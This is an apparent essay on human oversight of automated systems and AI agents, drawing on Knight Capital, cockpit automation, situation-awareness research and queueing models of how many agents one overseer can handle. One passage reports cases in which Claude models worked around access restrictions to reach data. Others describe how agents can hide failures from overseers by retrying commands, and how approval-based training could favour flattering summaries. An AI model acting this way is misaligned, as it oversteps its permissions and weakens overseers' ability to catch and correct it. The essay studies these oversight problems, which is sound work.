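Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains that a technician had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had since moved that counter and never retested the old code. When the new system accidentally switched the function on, the function kept sending orders even after customers' orders were complete. It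 turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 per second.

No one could have reviewed those trades one at a time, and no single trade mattered much. The damage grew for as long as the software ran, at an average of about $10 million per minute. When harm accumulates like this, its size depends on how quickly the overseer responds. At that average rate, an overseer who took 35 seconds to stop the software would have limited the loss to about $6 million.

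Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the disused function. The first came almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these were coming from. They had level 1 of situation awareness (seeing the position) without level 2 (understanding it). Because engineers misunderstood the cause, they then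 tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and didn't predict that this would activate the old function on those servers as well.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, was slower, and a person in the right place would have had time to act. The fund manager Waddell & Reed was selling $4.1 billion of E-Minis, futures contracts on an index of large American companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* relays that a sale of this size would usually take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 990 points, or about 9%, on the day.

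A timeline in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* shows that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 that afternoon. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied. The program kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose. Someone at the fund watching prices would have had about thirteen minutes to stop the program before the pause, which is ample time for a person to respond.

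The program's weakness was visible in its instructions, which treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. In a panic, trading is heavy because everyone is trying to sell the same thing, so the program would sell fastest when there were fewest real buyers. The fund could have worked this out in advance without forecasting any particular trade, though nobody could have predicted the price of an E-Mini from one second to the next that afternoon. How much of the fall was due to this one sale is disputed.

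### Too many agents at once

Agents now run for long periods without asking their users for anything. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, which asked users to approve commands. An automatic classifier now makes most of those decisions. One engineer typically has three or four sessions open at once and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Another works with Claude Code in bursts of about twenty minutes. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical. The ninefold figure covers all use of Claude Code, but it is a ratio and doesn't give the actual time between interruptions. For example, an interruption every two minutes would become one every eighteen.

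This frees people to supervise other agents in the meantime. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, called the number that one person can handle "fan-out". It depends on two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long an agent keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the overseer must spend with it before it can work alone again. While one agent works alone, the overseer has *NT* minutes to spend on others, at *IT* minutes each, which is enough for *NT*/*IT* of them. Adding the original agent gives

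$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can handle 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. If it could work unattended for 180 minutes, one person could handle 180/5 + 1 = 37.

That second result shows how easy the formula is to misuse. Neglect time is how long an agent runs before its work stops being acceptable, whereas the time between interruptions is how long it runs before it asks for something or finishes. An agent that has misunderstood its task can run for hours without an interruption, so its owner might believe its neglect time is seven hours when it is actually two minutes. The overseer can't know the real neglect time without projecting when the agent is likely to go wrong.

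Even when the neglect time is right, the formula also overestimates how many agents an overseer can handle. If each agent runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, five agents fill the overseer's entire 25-minute cycle. This leaves no slack, so the arrangement works only if the agents need help strictly in turn.

Suppose instead that the requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, with the same averages as before. Under a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times, and the overseer answering requests in order), 69% of requests will arrive while the overseer is busy with another agent, and the average wait is a little over six minutes. Suppose one of these requests is the first sign that the billing folder has gone into its ten-minute holding area. The overseer needs only 35 seconds to deal with it, but has to answer earlier requests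 first, and will be too late about 26% of the time. With three agents instead of five, that falls to 8%.

Assuming that requests arrive at random is still fairly optimistic, because agents often share a possible cause of failure. They may run on the same model, follow the same mistaken instruction or depend on the same server. If all five need help at the same moment and the overseer spends five minutes on each, the third waits ten minutes and the last waits twenty. Three of the five would miss a ten-minute deadline.

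Switching between agents also takes time. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied operators controlling several drones at once, added waiting time to the fan-out formula, including the time before an operator notices that a vehicle needs attention. If the overseer also has to work out what an agent has been doing at each switch, and this adds the remote operators' 162 seconds to the five minutes, fan-out drops from 5 to about 3.6.

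More agents can also leave the overseer less time to respond. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate work to other agents, the tempo and scale of activity rise, and less time passes between a failure and its consequences. The overseer then has more problems to handle and less time for each. They reason from how such systems work and do not measure how much time people lose.

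Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing agents as allocating attention, whereas older software needed only commands. An overseer with five agents has to guess which one will most need watching in the next few minutes. Requests for help are a poor guide, because an agent about to delete the wrong folder may not detect the mistake and so may not send one.

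## How well do people predict what an automated system will do next?

Airline pilots were guessing what an automated system would do next long before anyone supervised an AI agent. In the 1980s, airlines introduced "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management system could fly most of the route. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, reported that pilots of these aircraft kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. These questions roughly match the three levels of situation awareness.

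Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that cockpit equipment worked "as advertised", but that it demanded more planning and monitoring from pilots even as it reduced their physical work. The resulting problem, which researchers call automation surprise, is that a system does something its operator didn't expect. Often the system is following its rules correctly.

### Surprised pilots

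Wiener (1989) found that Boeing 757 pilots generally liked the new aircraft. But about 55% of those who had flown it for more than a year agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when the plane's automation surprised them. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, but their reports show how the surprises happened. In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't picture the descent path that the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what it did to follow that path. Another 28 reports described the system changing mode without a command from the crew.

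One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the planned altitude in the computer. Because of the outdated altitude, the aircraft stayed level when it reached the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why. After they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, and the dive set off an alert at air traffic control.

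Sarter and Woods then tested pilots' foresight directly. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of glass-cockpit experience, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. The researchers built situations into the flight that earlier pilots had found confusing and asked questions during quiet moments without stopping the simulation.

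| What the pilot had to know or predict | Pilots who got it right |
|---|---|
| The two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 |
| The entire sequence of indications during takeoff | 1 of 20 |
| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| What the system does if the pilot sets too steep a climb | 9 of 20 |
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 of 20 |

The last question matters most for safety. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle (which controls engine power) pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. When the researchers explicitly asked about it, three realized their mistake, and two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand.

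A pilot could fail some of these questions and still fly well. Someone who can't name the next indication on the display may still know that the aircraft is about to accelerate, and fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of several routine tasks, such as changing the route. But each question gave the pilot a hint that there was something to foresee, and in a real aborted takeoff the pilot would have neither that hint nor time to think.

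Experience made a major difference to only three of the tasks. One was the question about climbing too steeply, which nine of the 14 experienced pilots and none of the six trainees answered correctly. In that situation, the system switches to another mode to protect the airspeed, so the rate of climb can change sharply without any action by the pilot. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots learn a few reliable methods and stick to them, so they can work around gaps in their knowledge without discovering those gaps. After the flight, one participant commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Overseers may therefore feel confident that they can predict a system because their understanding of it has rarely been tested.

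These results are more than thirty years old and concern one aircraft. But the system followed fixed rules and the pilots had trained on it for their job, advantages that few overseers of AI agents have.

### When researchers scored predictions of AI behavior

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored people's predictions of much simpler systems. Each agent moved around a small grid with walls and colored blocks, following one of ten hand-written programs. One agent walked up until it hit a wall and then walked down again, while another carried green blocks toward a corner. Participants watched three recordings of an agent, then saw 20 steps of a new run and predicted its next five actions. There were six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

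The researchers were mainly interested in how people compared with ROTE, their prediction software. ROTE has a language model write many small programs that might explain what an agent has done so far. It gives more weight to the programs that fit best and runs them to predict what the agent will do next. When predicting several steps ahead, ROTE got 52% of the scripted agents' actions right, and the difference between its accuracy and people's was not statistically significant. People were probably far from perfect too, though this result doesn't show that they also scored 52%.

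This result is discouraging because the agents follow a short program and have only six possible actions. But participants had seen very little of each agent, and nobody had told them its rules. A developer who has used the same coding agent for months should predict its actions better than someone new to it.

Twenty-five people also predicted the moves of other people who were acting out the same ten scripts. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down. People did much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, although they also did better on one patrol route. People seem to predict partly by working out what someone is trying to achieve. That should help overseers predict AI agents, whose users usually tell them the goal, as long as the agent pursues it in a way the overseer would expect.

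Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on language-model agents doing household chores in a simulator. ROTE correctly predicted which of 19 tools an agent would use next 54% of the time, compared with 33% for the best language model asked directly for a prediction. The predictions didn't have to include what the agent would use the tool on. For an overseer, that would be like predicting that a coding agent will delete a folder without knowing which one. The researchers didn't ask people to predict what these agents would do, so the experiment can't show whether an overseer would do better than ROTE.

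Earlier experiments measured whether explanations help people predict a model's answer to a new input. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on models that classified text or rows of data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, so an overseer who finds an explanation satisfying may be no better at predicting the model.

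Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, but those explanations can mislead readers about how the model will answer other questions. In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave the example of a model that explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, both answers are correct, but the explanation has led the reader to a wrong prediction. The explanations that Chen and colleagues tested often failed in this way, and the more plausible ones were not more reliable.

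People also have to predict where a model will succeed after seeing only a few of its answers. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in 2024 with about 19,000 examples across 79 kinds of task. Participants saw whether a model had answered one question correctly and judged what that implied about another. Their judgments were consistent enough for software to predict, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. A person who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easier one in the same subject, but people who assume this about a model will sometimes trust it on questions it gets wrong.

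The language models in these experiments are obsolete, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The mismatch could remain, because it comes partly from how people generalize. It may become harder to notice, since an overseer who sees fewer failures has less evidence about where the remaining ones are.

### Why agents are harder to project than autopilots

An autopilot has a limited number of modes that its makers can list in a manual. The flight management system on the 737-300 offered at least five ways to change altitude, which was enough to confuse pilots. A coding agent that can run commands has a practically unlimited number of ways to free up disk space. It could delete old folders, compress them, move them to another machine, or write a program that does one of these every night. An overseer may fail to predict the agent's action because they never thought of it.

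Agents can also act differently in identical situations, so even an overseer who knows an agent perfectly will sometimes be wrong. This happens because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can reduce this randomness by making the software always pick the most probable text, but that doesn't make the agent's choice obvious to the overseer.

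The agent's next step is also hard to predict because it depends on the agent's context, which is all the text it has received or produced so far. The surprised crew had overlooked a single altitude, which they could look up once they suspected it. An agent's context may include hundreds of pages of files and error messages that the overseer has never read. One line in an old log, such as "temporary, safe to remove", could change which folder the agent deletes.

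Updates can make an overseer's experience out of date. This happened to the pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey, whose 737-300s flew with three slightly different versions of the software. They sent in 54 reports of the computer rejecting what they typed, most often because the version on board needed a different format. Companies can update language models too, and Lou and colleagues point out that an agent's behavior can also change when somebody alters its standing instructions, gives it new tools, or lets it keep memories of earlier sessions. The user may not know about these changes.

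An overseer who reads an agent's plan may still mispredict its actions, because the agent may not follow the plan. It often writes the plan before opening the relevant files, then changes course when it sees what they contain. Even without new information, the agent's commands may differ from the plan because the model generates the two separately. This is the penguin problem again, except that the overseer may be relying on the plan to decide whether to let the agent continue.

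Agents are easier to predict than autopilots in some respects. Users can question them in plain language, and much of what they do is ordinary. A developer can reasonably expect a coding agent to run the tests after it changes a program, whereas a pilot could not learn from everyday life what happens to an autothrottle at 64 knots. Overseers may therefore find routine next steps fairly easy to forecast, but high accuracy on those steps is little evidence that they can predict the rare step they need to stop.

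### Will the agent's priorities hold?

Lou and colleagues argue that an overseer has to predict both an agent's actions and whether the objectives and constraints behind them will stay the same. A cleanup agent that was cautious in March might be bold in April because its maker has updated the model, or because it remembers that the user approved every deletion in March. In the second case, the overseer's own approvals helped change the behavior they are trying to predict.

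The term "projection congruence" describes how far a person and an agent expect similar futures and give competing objectives similar weight. Weight matters because two parties can agree on the facts and still act differently. For example, a developer and an agent might both recognize a 5% chance that some program still needs a folder. The developer would leave the folder alone, while the agent would delete it because its task is to free up space. An overseer who weighs the risk as the developer does would predict the wrong action, even knowing everything the agent knows.

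The overseer's task can be easier than this theoretical argument suggests. If a company kept using one version of a model, announced changes to its instructions, and switched off its memory, overseers would not need to foresee most changes in the agent's priorities, because the company would tell them. These measures keep the agent's priorities stable, but overseers may still misunderstand them.

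Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where the company's Claude models took actions that nobody intended. In some of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for instance to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

An overseer would reasonably have expected an agent to stop at a restriction and report that it couldn't continue. In these cases that prediction would have been wrong, even if the agent's goal was clear. The model may have put finishing the task ahead of respecting the restriction all along, and earlier sessions without restrictions would not have shown this. Anthropic's cases are a collection of known problems, not a random sample of sessions, so they don't show how often this happens. But they do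 show that predicting what an agent will do at a restriction requires knowing how it ranks its aims, and watching it work without restrictions doesn't reveal that.

### Twenty steps ahead

Even very good predictions of single steps can add up to a poor prediction of a whole session. If an overseer has probability *p* of predicting each step correctly, and the errors are independent, the probability of predicting all *n* steps correctly is

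$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

With 95% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost 0% |

The overseer would need 99.5% accuracy on each step to predict all 20 correctly nine times out of ten. Predicting fewer steps ahead is much easier. In the earlier example of a deletion with a two-second time budget, the developer needed 33 seconds of lead time, or about seven steps. At 95% accuracy per step, they would predict all seven correctly about 70% of the time.

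Errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because an overseer who has misunderstood what the agent is doing will probably be wrong several times in a row. Suppose the overseer is right about 99% of steps in nine sessions out of ten, but only 59% of steps in the tenth. The average is still 95%, but the chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly is 74%, compared with 36% if errors were independent. However, about 80% of the wrong predictions come from the session in which the overseer has misunderstood the agent, and that may well be the dangerous one.

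Errors can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If every 20-step session contains exactly one surprise, the overseer predicts 95% of the steps correctly but never a whole session. An overseer with an average accuracy of 95% per step could therefore predict anywhere from 0% to 95% of 20-step sessions without an error. Researchers who want to know how far ahead people can predict would have to test long forecasts directly.

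Long forecasts are likely to do worse than the formula suggests for another reason. An overseer who predicts one step at a time sees the result of each step before predicting the next. Someone forecasting all 20 steps in advance doesn't know what the agent will find in the files it opens, so their later predictions will usually be less accurate. If accuracy starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point per step, the chance of getting all 20 right is only about 4%.

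### Predicting the result without the steps

An overseer rarely needs to predict every step. A cleaning agent can delete ten old folders in more than 3.6 million orders, and the disk looks the same after all of them. An overseer who knows the agent's rule for choosing folders can predict the result without knowing the order. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has made a similar point about chess, where a weak player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.

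Some predictions even become safer over a longer horizon. Suppose there is a 10% chance at each step that the agent will delete something, independently of the other steps. An overseer can't say which step it will be, but the chance of at least one deletion in the next 20 steps is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Even with the best possible guess each time, the same overseer would have only a 12% chance of being right at every step about whether the agent will delete something. How well people can project an agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on what they are asked to predict.

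The chess example works because the predicted result is the grandmaster's goal. Harm from an agent is often a side effect. For example, an overseer can correctly predict that the agent will free up enough space and still not foresee the failed billing run. In Anthropic's cases, someone who predicted only that Claude would get the data could have been correct and still missed the problem, which was how Claude got it.

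An overseer can also predict that something will happen without knowing when. If each step takes five seconds, an 88% chance of a deletion within 20 steps means that one will probably happen sometime in the next 100 seconds. If the deletion becomes permanent after two seconds, the overseer has to be ready to act for the full 100 seconds or block access to the important folders beforehand.

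## Why does watching a reliable system weaken foresight?

Most people could spend 100 seconds ready to stop an agent, but an overseer may have to stay ready for months while the agent does nothing seriously wrong, which is much harder. When people hand a task over to automation and only watch it, they tend to lose track of the task and get worse at doing it themselves. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

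*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automation and takes over when it fails. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant or aircraft, which requires more skill than normal operation, but they now get less practice.

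Bainbridge also wrote that operators controlling a plant keep in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions that they expect to need later, rather than raw readings. This takes time to build up, and manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. If this is right, foresight is partly a by-product of control. An operator who is about to open a valve has to predict how the pressure will change and then finds out whether the prediction was right, while someone who only watches can skip the prediction.

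### How awareness slips away

Suppose the developer in the earlier example used to clean up the server by hand, working out for each old folder whether any program still needed it. Now the agent decides and the developer reads its decisions, which takes less thought. The developer also no longer sees warnings and error messages, because the agent handles them and reports only that it has finished. After fifty runs without a problem, the developer checks less often. Over the following year, they forget which programs use which disks and never learn about the new ones. When the agent prepares to delete the billing folder, the developer may see the command in time to stop it but expect nothing bad to happen.

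Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the first step, the move from active to passive thinking, in 1995. Their participants did a car navigation task with a simulated expert system, a program that could recommend or make decisions. At the lowest of five levels of control, participants decided everything themselves. At the next four levels, in order, the system offered advice, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or did everything alone. Then the system failed, and participants had to make the decisions.

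People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked manually. They could still report the basic information on the display (level 1 of situation awareness), but they understood less of what it meant (level 2). Endsley and Kiris therefore thought passive processing was the most likely cause, since the participants had evidently taken in the information. People lost less awareness under intermediate levels of control, which *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of cockpit automation, also notes. It is reasonable to infer that full automation weakens projection too, because people who misunderstand a situation will usually mispredict it.

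This suggests that making overseers read the screen won't be enough. A developer could repeat every folder's name and date without thinking about what uses the folder. In Festa and colleagues' EEG study, people who only monitored the task had lower awareness scores, which is consistent with this.

Automation can also hide a developing problem by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet toward the Pacific before the crew recovered it. A coding agent can similarly hide a problem by retrying a failing command until some variant works. The overseer sees the success and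 misses the sign that the agent is running into restrictions.

People also check a system less when it behaves consistently. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did two tasks by hand in a flight simulator while automation monitored the engines. They detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 80% when its reliability kept changing. But people whose only job was to watch the engines did well in both cases. In a 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload, reliability and consistency as influences on monitoring. Overseers who supervise several agents, or who have other work to do, resemble the participants who missed most of the failures.

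Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A coding agent's screen is busier than that, but very little of the text calls for action. Having overseers write a log probably wouldn't help much because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

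### Losing skill, or never gaining it

Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing the results. The first generation of operators to monitor automated plants had usually run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

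There is now some evidence that both problems occur with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of patients when working without the AI. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, and those without one averaged 67%.

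Neither study tested how well people foresee an AI system's mistakes. But a developer doesn't use their knowledge of the server when an agent does the work, so they may become better at predicting the agent's next command while getting worse at predicting its effect.

### The price of more automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a job, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse, and so did performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action. Most uses of agents involve choosing or taking actions. For the cleaning agent, the change would be from listing the folders by age to proposing which ones to delete.

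Other results are more mixed. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate colored boxes before they reached the center of a screen, at ten levels of automation. In some trials, the computer returned control to the students three times, for a minute each time. Students handled the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer carried it out. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's fuller account, shows that people recovered worse from failures when they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. It also reports that awareness was higher when the computer chose the strategy, perhaps because this freed people to look around.

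In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported that they did not find Onnasch's trade-off among professional nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators. Professionals who know a plant thoroughly may keep up with its automation better than students who have just learned a task. The trade-off is therefore a reasonable default expectation for people who oversee agents, but it may not hold for all of them. It may be weakest for overseers who have deep knowledge of the system the agent is working on, at least until that knowledge fades.

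### Drivers with less to do

Partially automated cars provide a large natural test, because they steer and control their speed while the driver has to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Supervising the car took about as much mental effort as driving it, but drivers looked away from the road about half a standard deviation more when the automation was on.

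Drivers also did more unrelated things, such as using their phones, but most of that difference came from three simulator samples. On real roads, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Two of the studies found that drivers with experience of the automation were more drawn to side tasks than newcomers. Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers become more likely to get bored and look for something to do as they get used to the system.

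Drivers can look at the road without foreseeing what will happen on it. One simulator study in the review came closer to measuring projection by recording how long 32 drivers looked at cues that let them anticipate other traffic. Those with automation looked at these cues longer than those driving manually. Another study, of 36 young drivers, found no difference in whether their eye movements anticipated hazards. Automation can therefore free people to look ahead, at least during a short drive in a simulator. It's less clear whether they keep doing so after a year of uneventful commuting, and the evidence on experienced drivers isn't encouraging.

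### The automation conundrum

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a general pattern, the automation conundrum, in which making a system more autonomous and reliable lowers its operators' awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over when needed.

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) outlines the human-autonomy system oversight model, which attributes weaker foresight mainly to reduced attention and engagement. People give a system less attention when they trust it or have other work to do, and they are less engaged when they leave more stages of a task to it. Lower attention and engagement both reduce situation awareness, and therefore the ability to intervene. A good interface can offset some of the loss by showing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Because improving reliability raises trust, an engineer can make the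 overseer less attentive without changing the interface.

The conundrum combines a claim about autonomy with a claim about reliability, and the evidence for them differs. Onnasch and colleagues' comparison of different amounts of automation supports the claim about autonomy. The claim about reliability relies more on studies of complacency, such as the engine-monitor study.

Suppose both claims are true. It still doesn't follow that better AI causes more harm. The expected harm from an agent is

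$$H = N \times f \times (1-c) \times s$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *f* is the chance of a harmful failure per task, *c* is the catch rate (the share of those failures that the overseer stops), and *s* is the average damage from each one that gets through. The conundrum implies that *c* falls as *f* falls. Total harm depends on which falls faster.

| Agent and overseer | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Catch rate | Failures that get through |
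|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent, alert overseer | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Much better agent, inattentive overseer | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Slightly better agent, inattentive overseer | 50 | 20% | 40 |

The much better agent does less harm even though its overseer has become four times less likely to catch a failure. The slightly better agent does twice as much harm as the unreliable one. With the same number of tasks and the same damage per failure, harm is certain to fall, even if the new overseer catches nothing, whenever

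$$\frac{f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{old}}} < 1 - c_{\text{old}}$$

If overseers used to catch 80% of failures, the agent has to become more than five times as reliable to guarantee an improvement, and more than a hundred times as reliable if they used to catch 99%. Improvements in AI are therefore most likely to backfire where human oversight used to work well.

Endsley reported that Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo's, drove 1,244 miles per disengagement (a return of control to the human driver) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. If disengagements are a fair stand-in for dangerous failures, which is doubtful, this 4.5-fold improvement would have guaranteed less harm per mile only if safety drivers had previously caught fewer than 78% of those failures. Human drivers, by comparison, went about 490,000 miles between crashes. Endsley concluded that until autonomous cars outperform people,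 they need drivers who are alert and able to intervene. The conundrum matters most during that period, when failures are too rare to keep drivers alert but too common for the car to do without a driver.

Companies may also respond to a better agent by using it more. If the much better agent in the table gets ten times as many tasks, 80 failures will get through where 20 did before. Giving it access to more important systems raises the damage from each failure. This deployment choice is predictable, since people have good reason to give more work to an agent that has earned their trust.

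So better AI probably does make overseers worse, in that they catch a smaller share of failures, but total harm can still fall. The overseer then provides less of the safety. In the table, the alert overseer stops 80 failures, while the inattentive one watching the much better agent stops two, so it is a mistake to rely on the second overseer as the main safeguard.

### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

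Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that developers measure success by speed and completed tasks, and treat oversight as a separate matter. Users then have to follow long streams of reasoning and tool calls with interfaces that don't support this. Habitually handing over work also erodes the judgment users need to oversee that work well.

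The position paper has no experiment of its own, but it cites good evidence that people over-rely on automated advice and some evidence that they take shortcuts with coding agents. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence is less direct. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which doesn't show that they would supervise an agent badly. Users' reports that monitoring agents is tedious are believable, but they don't measure a loss of ability.

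Testing the stronger claim, that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, would require a study that follows the same overseers for months and compares them with people who kept doing the work themselves. No such study appears to exist. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military AI and identified human supervision as among the things that agents strain, but they did not assess it because doing so requires research with human participants.

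Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent, and if developers count that approval as success, training will favor confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next overseer less careful, and the loop repeats. The mechanism is plausible, and models already learn to flatter users for similar reasons. But the paper presents the loop as a risk rather than a finding, and whether it happens depends on how developers use approvals.

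The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as part of a longer plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people won't manage it. Falling catch rates over a long session of approvals would be more direct evidence, though they could reflect ordinary tiredness as well as lost ability.

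### Saving attention for where it matters

Much of what looks like complacency may be good sense. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should check. Someone who checks a reliable system at the best rate will still miss some failures, because catching them would take more extra effort than it was worth.

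Suppose checking a step takes ten seconds and repairing the damage from a bad one takes five hours. Even if the check catches every bad step, it saves time only when the chance of damage is above 1 in 1,800. If the agent makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 steps, checking every step takes more time than it saves. But if all the harmful mistakes are deletions, and one step in a hundred is a deletion, then 1 in 100 deletions is harmful, so the overseer should check every deletion and skip the other steps.

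This is a strong reply to anyone who wants overseers to pay constant attention. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of it, since they treat expert attention as scarce and want to reserve it for decisions that require human judgment. But overseers then have to know where the danger is. It's easy to see that deleting files is riskier than reading them, but recognizing that one particular folder matters takes knowledge of the billing program. Saving attention is reasonable for a developer who has that knowledge, but it also removes the practice that keeps the knowledge fresh. The developer may still believe they are checking the right things long after their choices have become poor.

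Overseers could get some of that practice deliberately. Bainbridge suggested short periods of manual control in each shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. She thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI.

Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. But *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) reports that people used to flawless automation respond poorly to its first failure, and cites an experiment in which experience with imperfect automation improved performance once people had adapted to it. Telling overseers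 that some errors are tests, and revealing each test afterward, should reduce the damage to trust. Airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into their X-ray pictures.

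## Does showing an agent's plans and predictions help?

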